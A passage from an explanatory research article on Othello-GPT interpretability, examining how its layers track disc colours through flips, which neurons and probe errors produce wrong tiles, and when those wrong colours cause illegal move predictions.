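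That measurement leaves out empty tiles, so the drop can't come from late boards having fewer of these easy tiles. The drop fits the depth argument, since chains of flips can get longer as the game goes on, and longer chains need more layers. But a network that relied on many unreliable rules would show a similar drop, because each extra flip is another chance for a rule to fail.

Chawla and colleagues found a related pattern in their network trained on both Othello and NoMidFlip, the variant that flips only the outermost two discs of a line. On tiles whose colour differs between the two games, the accuracy of the NoMidFlip labels fell steadily with the move number. The probe after layer 4 was the most accurate throughout, so later layers didn't improve these labels. This network also has to infer which game is being played, so not all its errors are failures to track flips.

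### What rising accuracy leaves open

A rise in accuracy doesn't show why the newly correct tiles were wrong in earlier layers. A disc may have had a stale colour, an early layer may have flipped it by mistake, or the network may not have determined its colour yet. In that last case, the probe still has to pick a label even if "mine" and "yours" are almost equally likely, so such a disc counts as wrong about half the time. When a later layer determines the colour, accuracy rises even though there was no earlier colour to correct.

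The table also shows only net changes. Layer 2 leaves 1.5 fewer wrong tiles per board than layer 1, but it may have fixed 1.5 and broken none, or fixed 4 and broken 2.5. In the D3 example, one tile went from right to wrong and back within a single layer, so correct tiles do sometimes become wrong.

Some of the rise in accuracy across layers might come from the probes. Nanda and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer, so accuracy would increase if the same information became easier to read in later layers. They found that the probes for different layers point in similar directions, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

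Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained their own eight-layer network and also saw probe accuracy rise with depth, for both random seeds they report. They looked for dictionary features that distinguish empty tiles and the two players' discs. In layers 1 and 3 (2 and 4 in their numbering), these features were concentrated on the central tiles and along the edges. Du and colleagues suggest the features could be following the central tiles, which flip often. But they selected features by how well each one identifies a tile's state, and did not check whether the tile had recently flipped.

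They also looked for features that mark a disc as stable, meaning that it can't flip for the rest of the game. Such a feature would be useful because a stable disc's colour can't become stale, so the network could copy it safely. The strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3, but the results varied between seeds. The rule for labelling discs as stable also ignores colour. It counts any edge disc next to a corner disc as stable, but a white disc on b1 next to a black one on a1 flips if Black plays c1.

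The accuracy figures don't show whether later layers correct stale colours. That would require comparing each wrong label with the history of its disc and then following it through the layers. The closest analysis is a case study of a single neuron, which tracks a different kind of error.

### The A4 rule

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* starts from one disc that the network is slow to label. In the first game the note examines, somebody plays A4 at move index 5. After layer 0, "mine" and "yours" are about equally likely for C4. After layer 1 the network correctly has it as "yours". (Letters stand for rows here, so B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line below A4.)

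In layer 1, the attention heads push C4 towards "mine" by 0.19 and the MLP pushes it towards "yours" by 0.77, where only the relative sizes matter. It's unclear from the note whether the move at A4 flipped C4. If it did, this is the same sequence as in the D3 example, where attention restored the colour from before the move and the MLP changed it.

Neuron L1N421 makes the largest contribution, about 37% of the change. This is the neuron from the previous section that pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" after A4. Two other neurons that affect several tiles in the same column account for about another 30%.

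Almost all of the input to L1N421 comes from layer 0. About 60% of it reflects only that somebody has played A4, partly through the move's embedding and partly through a layer 0 neuron that detects a disc there. Most of the rest comes from layer 0's attention heads, which the note doesn't interpret. The rule that depends only on A4 having been played accounts for 20–25% of the change in C4 (60% of 37%).

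A4 doesn't always flip discs in this column, since it can flip discs along its row or a diagonal instead. In 13 of the 50 games checked in the note, B4 or C4 was not "yours" after A4. L1N421 didn't fire in the 6 games where at least one of the two tiles was empty, but it fired anyway in the other 7, where at least one was "mine".

The neuron's rule requires discs on B4 and C4 but ignores their colours. It doesn't need to check D4, which is a central tile and so is never empty. Assuming A4 was played in all 50 games, the rule's conditions held in 44, and the rule gave the right labels for B4 and C4 in 37 of those (84%).

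The note also traced how an empty B4 keeps L1N421 from firing. If B4 is filled, the three layer 0 heads that track filled tiles send a strong negative signal to a layer 0 neuron, L0N377. If B4 is empty, that signal is absent, so L0N377 fires and suppresses L1N421. Layer 0 has no equally simple check for colour, because its heads don't have access to a board state.

The seven misfires affected nine tiles. The table shows when the network arrived at "mine", the correct label for all nine. "Undecided" means neither label had a probability above 80%.

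| Game (move index) | Tile | Earlier readings | "Mine" after layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (35) | C4 | yours after layer 1, undecided after 2 | 3 |
| 12 (50) | C4 | yours after layer 2, undecided after 3 | 4 |
| 23 (25) | B4 and C4 | yours after layer 2, undecided after 3 | 4 |
| 26 (11) | B4 | yours after layer 0, undecided after 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 26 (11) | C4 | undecided after layers 0 to 2 | 3 |
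| 32 (54) | C4 | undecided after layers 0 to 2 | 3 |
| 39 (57) | C4 | yours after layer 0, undecided after 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 47 (40) | C4 | undecided after layer 0 | 1 |

All nine labels were right by layer 4, so later layers can outweigh a rule that gave the wrong answer. This doesn't guarantee that they can correct a missed flip, which is the reverse mistake. L1N421 treats a disc as flipped when it wasn't, and to undo that the network needs evidence that A4 didn't enclose the disc. A missed flip leaves a disc with its old colour, so the network needs evidence that a move did enclose it.

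The neuron L1N421 can't have caused all of these errors either. In games 26 and 39, one tile in each was already labelled "yours" after layer 0, before the neuron could act. Those two labels might have been stale placement colours, if the opponent placed the discs and a later move flipped them, but the note doesn't give the discs' histories. In game 47, C4's label became correct in the same layer where the neuron was pushing it towards the wrong colour.

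The note says that the network takes longer to settle on the right label in these games, but it gives no figures for comparable discs where the rule was right. It also doesn't test whether the labels settle sooner with the neuron switched off, or identify the components that brought them to "mine". Some of the "undecided" readings may come from the probe, since Nanda trained it on layer 6 and the note applied it to much earlier layers.

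### Networks with fewer layers

If later layers correct the wrong colours, a network without those layers should keep the errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* allows a rough test because it compares networks with one to eight layers, trained on more than 20 million random games.

The first layer produces a similarly accurate board in the networks with one, four and eight layers. The one-layer network therefore ends with roughly six wrong tiles per board, as the full network does after layer 0, while the deeper networks correct most of their wrong tiles in later layers. This suggests that about 91% accuracy is close to the best a single layer of this kind can get, even when it is trained to work alone.

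The paper also reports how often each network's predicted move was legal, using 29,500 predictions from 500 games. The smallest network, with one layer and one head, predicted a legal move 94.9% of the time. The best of the five reached 99.9%, and the other three were between 98.6% and 99.7%. The smallest network therefore predicted illegal moves about fifty times as often as the best one.

Better colours don't explain all of this, because the board labels don't drive the choice of move in the one-layer networks, where edits to the labels failed.

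Editing the layer's output in a one-layer network fails because only the final map to move scores comes after it, and that map is linear apart from a rescaling. Suppose a move is legal only if one tile is "yours" and the next is "mine". Changing the first label adds the same amount to the move's score whatever the second tile holds, so the map can't check the combination. The network therefore can't work out moves from a board that appears only after the last MLP.

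For the same reason, edits after the last layer of a deep network should have little effect. In the eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two. The failure in layer 6 needs another explanation because one full layer still follows it. The paper suggests that by then the network has already taken the board information it needs from the middle layers.

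The comparison shows that computing an accurate board takes several layers, but it doesn't show what those layers do. They might detect and fix mistakes, or they might just add evidence that the first layer didn't have.

### Repair or addition?

The probe's reading of a tile is a sum of contributions, so a wrong colour label can become correct without any component detecting the error. If we count contributions towards "mine" as positive and those towards "yours" as negative, the label changes whenever the running total changes sign.

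Suppose a rule in layer 1 misfires and contributes −2, and layers 2 and 3 then contribute +1.5 each. The running total is −2, then −0.5, then +1, so the tile goes from "yours" to "mine". We can't tell from these numbers whether the later layers are repairing an error or adding their own evidence. If we removed the misfire, the later layers would still contribute +3 if they were only adding evidence, but less if they were repairing an error, because there would be nothing left to repair.

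The bag-of-heuristics account suggests that later layers correct a stale colour by adding evidence that outweighs it. If the model works out the board from many local rules that are each right most of the time, a stale colour is one more piece of evidence and needs no special treatment.

The researchers who proposed this account say that some rules correct the errors of others, but they warn against taking "correct" literally, because some of the rules act in parallel. The neurons of one MLP all receive the same input at the same time, so none of them can respond to another's error. This must apply to the tile in game 47, whose colour became correct in the same layer where L1N421 misfired. The other eight tiles changed in later layers, where neurons could have responded to the error, but nobody has shown that they did. The researchers also can't rule out that the network has learned a single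 compact algorithm in addition to its rules.

The evidence for individual rules is good, but most of it comes from layers that compute moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found that short decision trees explain more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. By that layer, the model's representation of the board is almost complete. In the earlier layers, where most wrong colours become correct, fewer neurons follow short rules. Addition could still be the right description there, with each rule spread over many neurons.

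I expect both are true, since a later MLP can easily use an existing colour as an input and so respond differently when that colour is wrong. The most direct test is to put a wrong colour into the residual stream and see how the later layers respond.

### Putting a wrong board into the stream

In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) trained an Othello-GPT on 5 million games, then used the probe in reverse to construct a 512-number vector encoding any desired board in full. This vector replaced the whole residual stream after a chosen layer, and the remaining layers ran on it. Baldwin tried about 28,000 such replacements, each putting a board from one game into the move sequence of a different game.

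Replacements after layers 3 and 4 worked best, and the predicted moves then largely fitted the new board. With replacements after earlier layers, the reading mostly went back to the board of the actual game. With replacements after later layers, the vector lacked information that the network needed to work out legal moves. The layer numbers here are one lower than Baldwin's, which seem to start from 1.

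The middle layers can therefore correct a board that is wrong in many places at once. The replacement vector contains only the new board, so the information about the real game must have come back through attention to earlier positions. Stale colours enter by the same route. A head that copies a disc's colour from an earlier move can correct an error if the disc has not flipped since, but can introduce one if it has.

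The result doesn't show whether the later layers repair wrong colours or add the real game's colours regardless. The earlier positions still contained the real game, so the heads would have copied its colours whether or not the current board was wrong. Distinguishing the two would require measuring whether the later layers push harder against a wrong colour than they push towards the same tile's true colour in an unedited run.

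Two other experiments by Baldwin show the middle layers rebuilding labels. In one, Baldwin reversed the direction that represents whose turn it is, which should swap "mine" and "yours" across the whole board. The labels didn't change immediately, but over the following layers the network computed a new board that mostly fitted the reversed turn, even when the edit came as late as layer 2. The new board had mistakes, and in one example the network gave two illegal moves as much probability as the legal ones. The middle layers evidently compute labels from other information, including the turn, and don't just preserve the ones they receive.

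The other experiment used a network trained on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner of the board. When Baldwin edited the direction for the preferred corner, some tile labels changed as a side effect, then returned to their true values in the later layers. This resembles an accidental error more than deliberately replacing the board does, although the heads could still read the unedited earlier positions here too.

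Results from edits to single tiles are less consistent. In one example, Baldwin changed two discs by editing only after layer 3 and got nearly perfect predictions for the altered board, but Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers. One of the reasons they suggest is self-repair, known in language models as the Hydra effect. The strength of the edit could explain some of the difference, because a large enough edit will persist despite whatever the later layers add.

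### Backup components

Nanda saw one component compensate for a change elsewhere. The last MLP normally lowered the score of a particular move, but lowered it less after he altered activations inside the network. This resembles repair, though it involved a move's score rather than a tile's colour.

He links this redundancy to dropout, which the original training used. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training, so a network does better if it doesn't depend on any single component. He also often noticed neighbouring layers, such as 3 and 4, doing similar things. If several components contribute the same colour, the label can stay correct when one of them is wrong, even without a separate mechanism for correcting errors.

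*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average on boards with that pattern, compared with 0.031 on boards where a different pattern made the move legal. It fell below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of cases, and the paper concludes that the network has other ways of predicting these moves.

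The network doesn't seem to keep a second copy of the board in the same place. The same paper removed each tile's label directions from the stream after layer 5 and trained new linear probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than guessing among three labels, compared with 99.4% before the removal. If the network restores a colour after an edit at that point, it has to recompute the colour, fetch it from another position or use information that a linear probe can't read.

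The most successful edits can't show whether later layers correct the wrong colours, because they change every layer. If a layer restores the true colour, the next edit overwrites it. Lee and colleagues edit the latest position at every layer and try many strengths for each board, and Chawla and colleagues also edit all eight layers at once. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that editing every layer may push the network harder than necessary, and list single-layer edits and possible compensation by later layers as open questions.

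## On which boards does the model end with wrong tiles?

Linear probes read the board best after layer 6. At that point, Nanda and colleagues find an average of 0.26 wrong tiles per board, and Cao and colleagues find 0.33. An average of 0.26 means that at most 26% of boards contain a wrong tile, so at least 74% are completely right.

By comparison, the best classifier Garg trained without flips would get about 12 discs wrong on an average board. The network therefore replaces nearly all the placement colours that flips have made wrong.

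### Late boards

The mistakes become more common late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate near the end. They also found that, as the game goes on, there are proportionally more boards for which the probe doesn't get all 64 tiles right at any layer.

Some of the increase in wrong tiles later in the game would happen even if late discs were no harder to track, because each move replaces an easy empty tile with a disc. There are 14 discs after move 10 and 59 after move 55, so a constant error rate per disc would produce about four times as many wrong tiles on the later board. However, the thesis that proposed the previous colour circuit left out empty tiles and still found a drop in accuracy within each layer.

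Chess has the opposite problem, because captures empty the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested probes on 15,000 chess games and found that they get steadily worse at reading the pieces late in the game. Overall accuracy stays high because the probes get the many empty squares right. For Othello, the most useful figure would be the best layer's accuracy on discs alone at each move.

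### Colours and tiles

For the 6 × 6 network, the researcher trained separate yes-or-no probes for "mine" and "yours". The "yours" probe was about 5 percentage points more accurate, or 1.8 of the 36 tiles. The researcher attributes this to some "yours" labels being easy to find, since the disc just placed and all the discs it flipped must be yours.

The gap between "mine" and "yours" reflects how easily a probe can find each label. It tells us little about missed flips, and it doesn't show that the network gets more of the "mine" discs wrong. Empty tiles can be read perfectly from the middle of layer 0 onwards, so every mistake in a single reading of the board swaps "mine" and "yours" and counts against both labels equally. The gap can arise only because separate probes can give contradictory results, such as "no" from both for the same disc. It is also larger than the total number of wrong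 tiles in the best layers, where a three-way probe is more than 98% accurate and so gets fewer than 0.72 tiles wrong.

We know even less about individual tiles. The rim and the inside of the board differed in the copying test, but that test didn't compare the labels with the true board. Counting mistakes tile by tile also requires checking the games. Cao and colleagues found that their collection of 990,623 games is cut off partway through one opening, so only 10.78% of games start with e6, instead of the 25% that the board's symmetry requires. Tiles that should behave identically may therefore have different averages because of the games rather than the network.

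### What stale colours would look like

If the model copies a disc's colour from an earlier move and doesn't correct it, the colour is wrong only if the disc has flipped an odd number of times since then. If stale colours cause the remaining mistakes, each wrong label should match a colour the disc had at an earlier move. Discs that have never flipped, including all corner discs, should have no mistakes of this kind.

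This is a prediction, because nobody has compared the wrong labels with the discs' histories. That comparison would also distinguish stale colours from errors caused by the misfiring rules in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which can give a disc a colour it has never had.

An experiment by Garg comes close to testing whether wrong tiles mostly show the colour the disc had when it was placed. Garg gave a linear probe the placement colours as well as the residual stream, and its accuracy rose from 98.6% to 98.9%, which removes about a fifth of the wrong tiles. If most wrong tiles showed the placement colour, the probe could have learned to subtract some of it, and we might expect a bigger gain. But the gain could still be small, because a linear probe has to subtract the same amount whether or not the disc has flipped, and the stream may already contain the placement colour. The result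 is therefore only weak evidence against stale placement colours, and a stale colour can also be one that the disc took on later.

The model should make more mistakes on discs that have just flipped, because earlier positions hold only the discs' old colour. The direction of the mistake should alternate with each move since the flip. A disc flipped by the latest move is yours, so it reads as mine if the network misses the flip. A disc flipped one move earlier is mine and would wrongly read as yours.

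Nobody has published this breakdown, but the FLIPPED probe gives a rough upper limit on missed flips from the latest move. After layer 5, it makes about 6 mistakes per 100 hits. Even if all of these were missed flips, an average of three flipped discs per move would give only about 0.17 missed flips per board. The colour probe gets about 0.4 tiles per board wrong at the same layer. If the two probes miss the same flips, more than half of the wrong tiles must come from older flips or other causes.

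The single-flip comparison by Cao and colleagues isn't enough to show on which boards the model ends with wrong tiles. It covers only moves 10 to 34 that flip a single disc, so it leaves out the end of the game and most of the cases that should be difficult.

**Long lines.** To flip a line of $n$ discs, the network needs the right labels for those discs and the one at the far end, $n+1$ in all. If each label had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong for 6% of single-disc flips and 17% of five-disc flips. A wrong label doesn't always prevent the flip, but when it does, the whole line can keep its old colour. Mistakes should therefore be more common on long lines, and the wrong tiles should often be next to each other, but neither prediction has been tested.

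When a move flips discs in three directions, the network has to find three lines. If it misses one, it should get the discs on that line wrong and those on the other two right. This prediction is also untested, but would be easy to check because the true board shows which discs belong to which line.

**Flips that depend on other flips.** We can give each flip a depth:

$$D = 1 + \max_{r \in L} D_r$$

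Here $L$ contains the enclosed discs and the disc at the far end of the line, and $D_r$ is the depth of the latest flip of disc $r$ before this move (0 if it has never flipped). In the opening d3, c3, b3, b2, the flips have depths 1, 2, 1 and 3.

If each layer can resolve only one or two further steps of such a chain, the remaining mistakes should occur mostly on the deepest flips, but nobody has sorted mistakes by depth.

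All of these conditions become more common as the board fills up, so a simple count would show more mistakes on long lines even if length had no effect. Comparisons therefore need to be between discs at the same move number. Cao and colleagues call move number the strongest nuisance variable in their data, so they sample the same number of cases at each move.

### Tiles that no longer matter

Nanda and colleagues leave open two explanations for the drop in accuracy late in the game. The network may be unable to work out the full board and so rely on simpler rules for choosing moves. Or the simpler rules may be good enough that training never rewarded tracking the board perfectly. Few tiles are empty late in the game, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a rule such as "this tile is empty and surrounded by my discs" might often be enough.

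There is some support for simpler rules. From about move 30 onwards, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appears in an earlier layer than the correct board. This still happens when the test includes only the tiles that make each legal move playable, so the delay affects some tiles that matter for the next move. Those tiles could still become correct in a later layer, so the delay doesn't show that the model ends with wrong tiles.

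Rofin and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing tiles that affect the next legal moves with tiles that don't. They trained a separate probe for each position, so their result doesn't simply reflect the stage of the game. The 95% confidence interval for the combined influence of all three parts of the training signal was 12.14 to 19.05 for tiles that affect the next legal moves and 4.42 to 10.07 for the others. They think the difference in probe performance grows with depth because the next prediction shapes the deepest layers most.

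Stale colours could produce some of this difference. Tiles that don't affect the next move may also have flipped more often, and the comparison doesn't control for the number of flips.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how trained networks generalised when adapted to small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the state of the board. The Othello networks generalised according to the set of legal next moves more than according to the board itself. This is consistent with a network that learns the board mainly as far as it needs to predict legal moves, but the test measures how a network adapts to new tasks, not which tiles are wrong in the original network.

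A cleaner test uses discs with no empty tiles in their row, column or diagonals. No future move can flip such a disc, and its colour can't affect any future move, so the network could lose track of it without predicting moves any worse. If the mistakes happen because the network loses track of tiles it no longer needs, accuracy on a disc should drop once the last empty tile on its lines has been filled. If stale colours cause the mistakes, we would expect accuracy to recover, because the disc's last flip becomes older and more positions hold its final colour.

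### Overwriting in the last layers

Later layers could also introduce errors into a board that was already correct. In the 6 × 6 network, accuracy starts to fall after the attention heads of layer 5, and the researcher who studied it identified one neuron as a possible cause. This neuron raises the score for F2 when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's tile and F4 holds one of the current player's tiles, which makes F2 a legal move.

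The direction that raises this score overlaps with the directions for some tiles. When the neuron promotes F2, it also pushes E3 towards "yours" and D4 towards "mine". These two tiles are on a diagonal from F2, and those colours would also make F2 legal. But the neuron responds only to the column, so if E3 is "mine", the neuron pushes it towards the wrong label.

Overwriting probably explains little of the error in the larger network. Cao and colleagues measured a rise in the number of wrong tiles from 0.33 after layer 6 to 0.36 after layer 7, so the net damage accounts for less than a tenth of the final mistakes. The last layer might damage more tiles than that and repair others, which would not show in the totals. Overwriting also poorly explains the boards that Nanda and colleagues never found fully right, since a board that was fully right before the last layers would have counted as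 right.

### Mistakes by the probe

The network may also represent the right colour while the probe misreads it. Garg's linear probe gets 0.9 tiles wrong per board after layer 6, while Nanda and colleagues' probe gets 0.26 wrong on the same released network. Garg trained the probe on only about 4,700 positions per tile and treats the result as a lower bound on accuracy. Most of the 0.9 wrong tiles therefore seem to be probe errors, although the two probes were also tested on different positions.

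Cao and colleagues compared two kinds of probe on the same activations after layer 5. An ordinary linear probe got 0.40 tiles wrong per board, and one with 58% of the parameters got 0.51 wrong. A better probe might get fewer than 0.26 wrong, but we don't know how low the number could go.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) warns that probes can rely on spurious correlations, which may have affected one of Baldwin's edits. Baldwin changed A1 from white to black, which shouldn't have affected the legal moves, but the reading of neighbouring B2 also changed to black and the network gave a legal move at B4 a low probability. The directions for A1 and B2 overlap. Baldwin couldn't tell whether the network mixes the two tiles or the probe had learned to use B2 as a clue to A1.

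A probe that uses neighbours as clues should make mistakes on discs whose colour differs from the discs around them. A missed flip should usually cause a mistake on a disc that matches its neighbours, because the discs in a line that has just flipped all have the same colour.

Passes can also create false mistakes, because Nanda and colleagues label discs by whether the move number is odd or even. After a pass, a network that tracked the board perfectly would appear to have every disc wrong. If this happened on one board in every 200, and that board had 55 discs, it would produce 0.28 wrong tiles per board on average, about as many as they found in total. Passes mostly happen late in the game, so they could exaggerate the late drop. But Cao and colleagues, whose labels allow for passes, still find 0.33 wrong tiles per board, so mislabelling can't be the main cause of the mistakes they count.

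### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations lead to different patterns of mistakes:

| Cause | Discs most likely to be wrong | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale colour | Recently flipped, especially in long lines or deep chains | The wrong label matches a colour the disc had at a position the heads attend to |
| Unneeded tile | No empty tile left on any of its lines | Accuracy drops after the last such tile is filled, even for discs that have never flipped |
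| Overwriting | Close to moves the network is promoting | The label is right after layer 5 or 6 and wrong after layer 7 |
| Probe error | Different in colour from the discs around it | A better probe reads it correctly from the same activations |

A disc in the middle of a full board may be wrong both because its colour is stale and because training never pushed the network to correct a disc that no longer affects the next legal moves. One could separate these causes by sorting discs at the same move number by whether they flipped recently and whether they affect the next legal moves. If stale colours cause errors, recent flips should raise the error rate even among discs that affect those moves. If errors come only from discs that don't affect them, recent flips should make no difference among equally relevant discs.

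## When does a wrong tile colour lead to an illegal move?

After d3, c3, b3 it is White's turn. The disc on c3 is black because b3 has just flipped it. Suppose the network misses that flip and still has c3 as white. The two boards then give White almost the same legal moves:

| | a3 | b2 | c5 | d2 | d6 | e3 | f4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c3 black (true) | illegal | legal | legal | legal | legal | legal | legal |
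| c3 white (stale) | legal | illegal | legal | legal | legal | legal | legal |

White can play b2 because the black disc on c3 lies between b2 and the white disc on d4. If c3 were white, b2 would enclose nothing. A white disc on a3 encloses nothing because b3, c3 and d3 are all black and e3 is empty, but it would enclose b3 if c3 were white.

The other five moves stay legal for different reasons. No line connects f4 to c3. The diagonal from d2 through c3 continues to b4, which is empty, so White can't enclose anything along it whatever the colour of c3. With c3 white, e3 would enclose d3, but e3 is legal anyway because it encloses e4.

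### The general condition

A line from an empty tile makes that tile playable if it crosses one or more discs that are yours and then reaches one that is mine. Suppose the network has the wrong colour for a disc $k$ steps along a line. The error can matter only if every tile between the empty tile and that disc holds a disc that is yours, because an earlier empty tile or disc that is mine would already have determined whether the line makes the tile playable.

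Let $B$ be 1 if the line beyond the disc reaches one of my discs, either at once or after crossing only discs that are yours, and 0 otherwise. Whether the line makes the empty tile playable then depends on the disc's label:

$$V_{\text{mine}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } k = 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } k \ge 2 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{yours}} = B$$

A wrong tile colour can affect a move's legality only if it changes whether the line from the move's square through that tile permits the move. Even then, the legality changes only if no other line permits the move.

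| Position of the disc | Beyond it | "Yours" read as "mine" | "Mine" read as "yours" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next to the empty tile ($k = 1$) | $B = 1$ | legal move lost | illegal move added |
| Further away ($k \ge 2$) | $B = 0$ | illegal move added | legal move lost |

When the network misses a flip by the latest move, it treats a "yours" tile as "mine". This error on c3 removes the legal move b2 from White's options (first row) and adds the illegal move a3 (second row).

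Many wrong colours don't affect which moves are legal. If the network wrongly represented b3 as white, but not c3, White's legal moves would be the same as on the true board. Errors can also cancel out. If the network represented both b3 and c3 as white, a3 would look illegal again, because the disc next to it would be White's own.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* shows this dependence in a trained network. Hazineh and his co-authors edited tile labels on one board, and a move's score rose when the edits made it legal and fell when they made it illegal.

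The condition also limits which illegal moves a wrong colour can explain. It can't explain a move to an occupied tile, because a tile with the wrong colour is still occupied. Under Cao and colleagues' classification, a3 is a move to an empty tile that encloses nothing. Moves that would be legal only for the other player more likely come from a mistake about whose turn it is, although a wrong colour could produce one by coincidence.

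### How often the top choice is illegal

Li and colleagues had the network predict the next move at every step of their held-out games and checked whether its most probable move was legal. Most later work uses the same measure.

| Network | Test games | Illegal top choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on random games | held-out random games | 0.01% |
| 6 × 6 board | random games | 0.03% |
| Transformer of Vafa and colleagues | held-out random games | 0.1% |
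| Original design, trained on championship games | held-out championship games | 5.17% |
| The same championship network | 1,000 random games | about 5% |

A rate of 0.01% is about one illegal top choice in every 170 full games. The held-out set has almost 3.8 million games, so it should contain around 20,000 illegal top choices, which is plenty to study.

The 6 × 6 network's top choice was always legal for the first 11 moves and for the last one. It was most often illegal at move 27 of at most 32, where the rate was 1.4%. The researcher who trained the network thinks this is probably because its representation of the board gets less accurate as the game goes on. The last move is easy because only one tile is still empty.

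The 1.4% peak may be unreliable, though. Even if the network made no mistakes at any other move, a 1.4% error rate at one move out of about 31 would average out to 0.045%, more than the reported 0.03%. The two figures therefore probably come from different samples of games, and the peak may come from a small one.

The last row of the table comes from Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues' *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024). They tested the network trained on championship games on random games, which look quite different. Its mistakes were most common between moves 10 and 30. After 15 moves, for example, 12% of its top choices were illegal.

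The championship network also represents the board less accurately. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probes had an error rate of 9.4% on it, or about six tiles per board, compared with 1.7%, or about one tile, on the network trained on random games. We'd expect this if wrong tiles cause illegal moves. But the championship network was also trained on far fewer games, all played to win, which could have made both its board and its choice of moves worse without one causing the other.

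### What the top choice hides

Othello-GPT spreads its probability almost evenly over the moves it treats as legal. If it represented c3 as white with certainty, it would give a3 and the five unaffected moves about one sixth each, so a3 would be the top choice only about one time in six. If its representation of c3 were uncertain, a3 would get less probability than each of the other five and would never be the top choice. Losing the legal move b2 would not make the top choice illegal.

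Cao and colleagues therefore added up the probability of all illegal moves, averaging over 1,000 games. The total stays low but rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% after move 58, when only two tiles are empty. If the network sampled its moves from these probabilities, about one in 14 would be illegal at that point. The average doesn't show whether every board has a little probability on illegal moves or, for example, one board in seven has half its probability on them and the rest have none.

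Chawla and colleagues also score the whole prediction. Their score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, U)},$$

where $P$ gives equal probability to every legal move, $Q$ is the network's prediction, $U$ gives equal probability to every possible move, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. On a board with eight legal moves, the 0.995 of their network for ordinary Othello corresponds to about 1% of the probability going to illegal moves, if the legal ones share the rest equally. This is a hundred times the 0.01% for illegal top choices, although the two figures come from different networks and measure different things.

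Another option is to take the $N$ most probable moves on a board with $N$ legal ones, as in the editing experiments. This would count two errors in the c3 example, one for a3 and one for b2. But it still misses moves that have lost only part of their probability. When *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* switched off the neurons for a pattern that makes a move legal, the move became less probable, but the share of boards with no illegal move among the top $N$ fell only from 99.996% to 99.4%. Illegal moves start with almost no probability, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them.

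### How much do wrong colours matter?

The best evidence that colours drive moves comes from Nanda and colleagues, whose colour edits cut errors against the altered board from 2.72 to 0.10. Such edits can be used to produce illegal moves deliberately by giving the network a wrong colour.

We can use these results to estimate how many illegal moves the remaining wrong tiles should cause. Before the edits, the errors amounted to 1.4 misplaced moves per changed disc, and in the FLIPPED experiment, which used discs that had just flipped, to 0.84. Suppose, more cautiously, that a wrong tile adds half an illegal move on average, that the network treats this move like a legal one, and that a board has seven legal moves. With 0.26 wrong tiles per board, the top choice would be illegal about

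$$\frac{0.26 \times 0.5}{7} \approx 1.9\%$$

of the time. The measured rate is almost 200 times lower. The estimate is rough, but the gap is too large to come from the rounding. Nearly all the tiles that the probes get wrong must therefore leave the top choice legal. Some of these tiles don't decide any move, and some are probably mistakes by the probe. In other cases the network may be only slightly wrong about the colour, or may have another way of finding the legal moves.

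In one chess model, making the probe's reading of the board worse did not produce more illegal moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* measured how often an opponent playing legal moves could get a model trained on 10 million random games to reply illegally. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 67% of games. One that chose moves to make the probe's reading as wrong as possible succeeded in 54%, and one that chose moves to make an illegal reply as probable as possible succeeded in 97%.

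The paper concludes that the board states its probes decode play no causal role in most of its models. But the probes read the last layer, where editing the board state has no effect in Othello-GPT either, so the chess result may partly reflect the choice of layer.

### Legal moves before the full board

If the network always worked out the full board and then derived the legal moves from it, the board should be correct no later than the layer where the moves are correct. Nanda and colleagues checked this by comparing the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 tiles correctly with the earliest layer at which the top $N$ moves were exactly the legal ones. They got the moves by converting the residual stream directly into move scores. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on.

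One misread tile in a far corner would delay the full board, so two easier tests were also used. One required only 90% of the tiles to be right, and the other required only a "minimum set", the tiles that make each legal move playable. After d3, c3, b3, for example, this set includes c3 and d4, which make b2 playable, but excludes b3. In both tests, the moves still sometimes came before the required tiles.

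The minimum set is an especially easy test of the board because it leaves out tiles that matter only for ruling out illegal moves. The network would also need those tiles to find the legal moves from colours alone, so it is more striking that the legal moves can appear before the board passes this test.

Late in the game, simple rules based on which tiles are empty may be enough to predict the legal moves. If every empty tile is a legal move, listing the empty tiles gives the right answer. If three out of four are legal, choosing three at random gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

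Colours still matter at this stage, though, since the colour edits worked almost as well on boards after move 30. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several circuits, or that it may apply simple rules in early layers and then use the board to refine the result.

Simple rules can let the network find legal moves even when it has a tile's colour wrong, because the rules may not use that colour. But they can also cause illegal moves when every colour is right, because a rule that doesn't check the whole line will sometimes choose a move that encloses nothing. An illegal move late in the game is therefore not enough to show that the network had a colour wrong.

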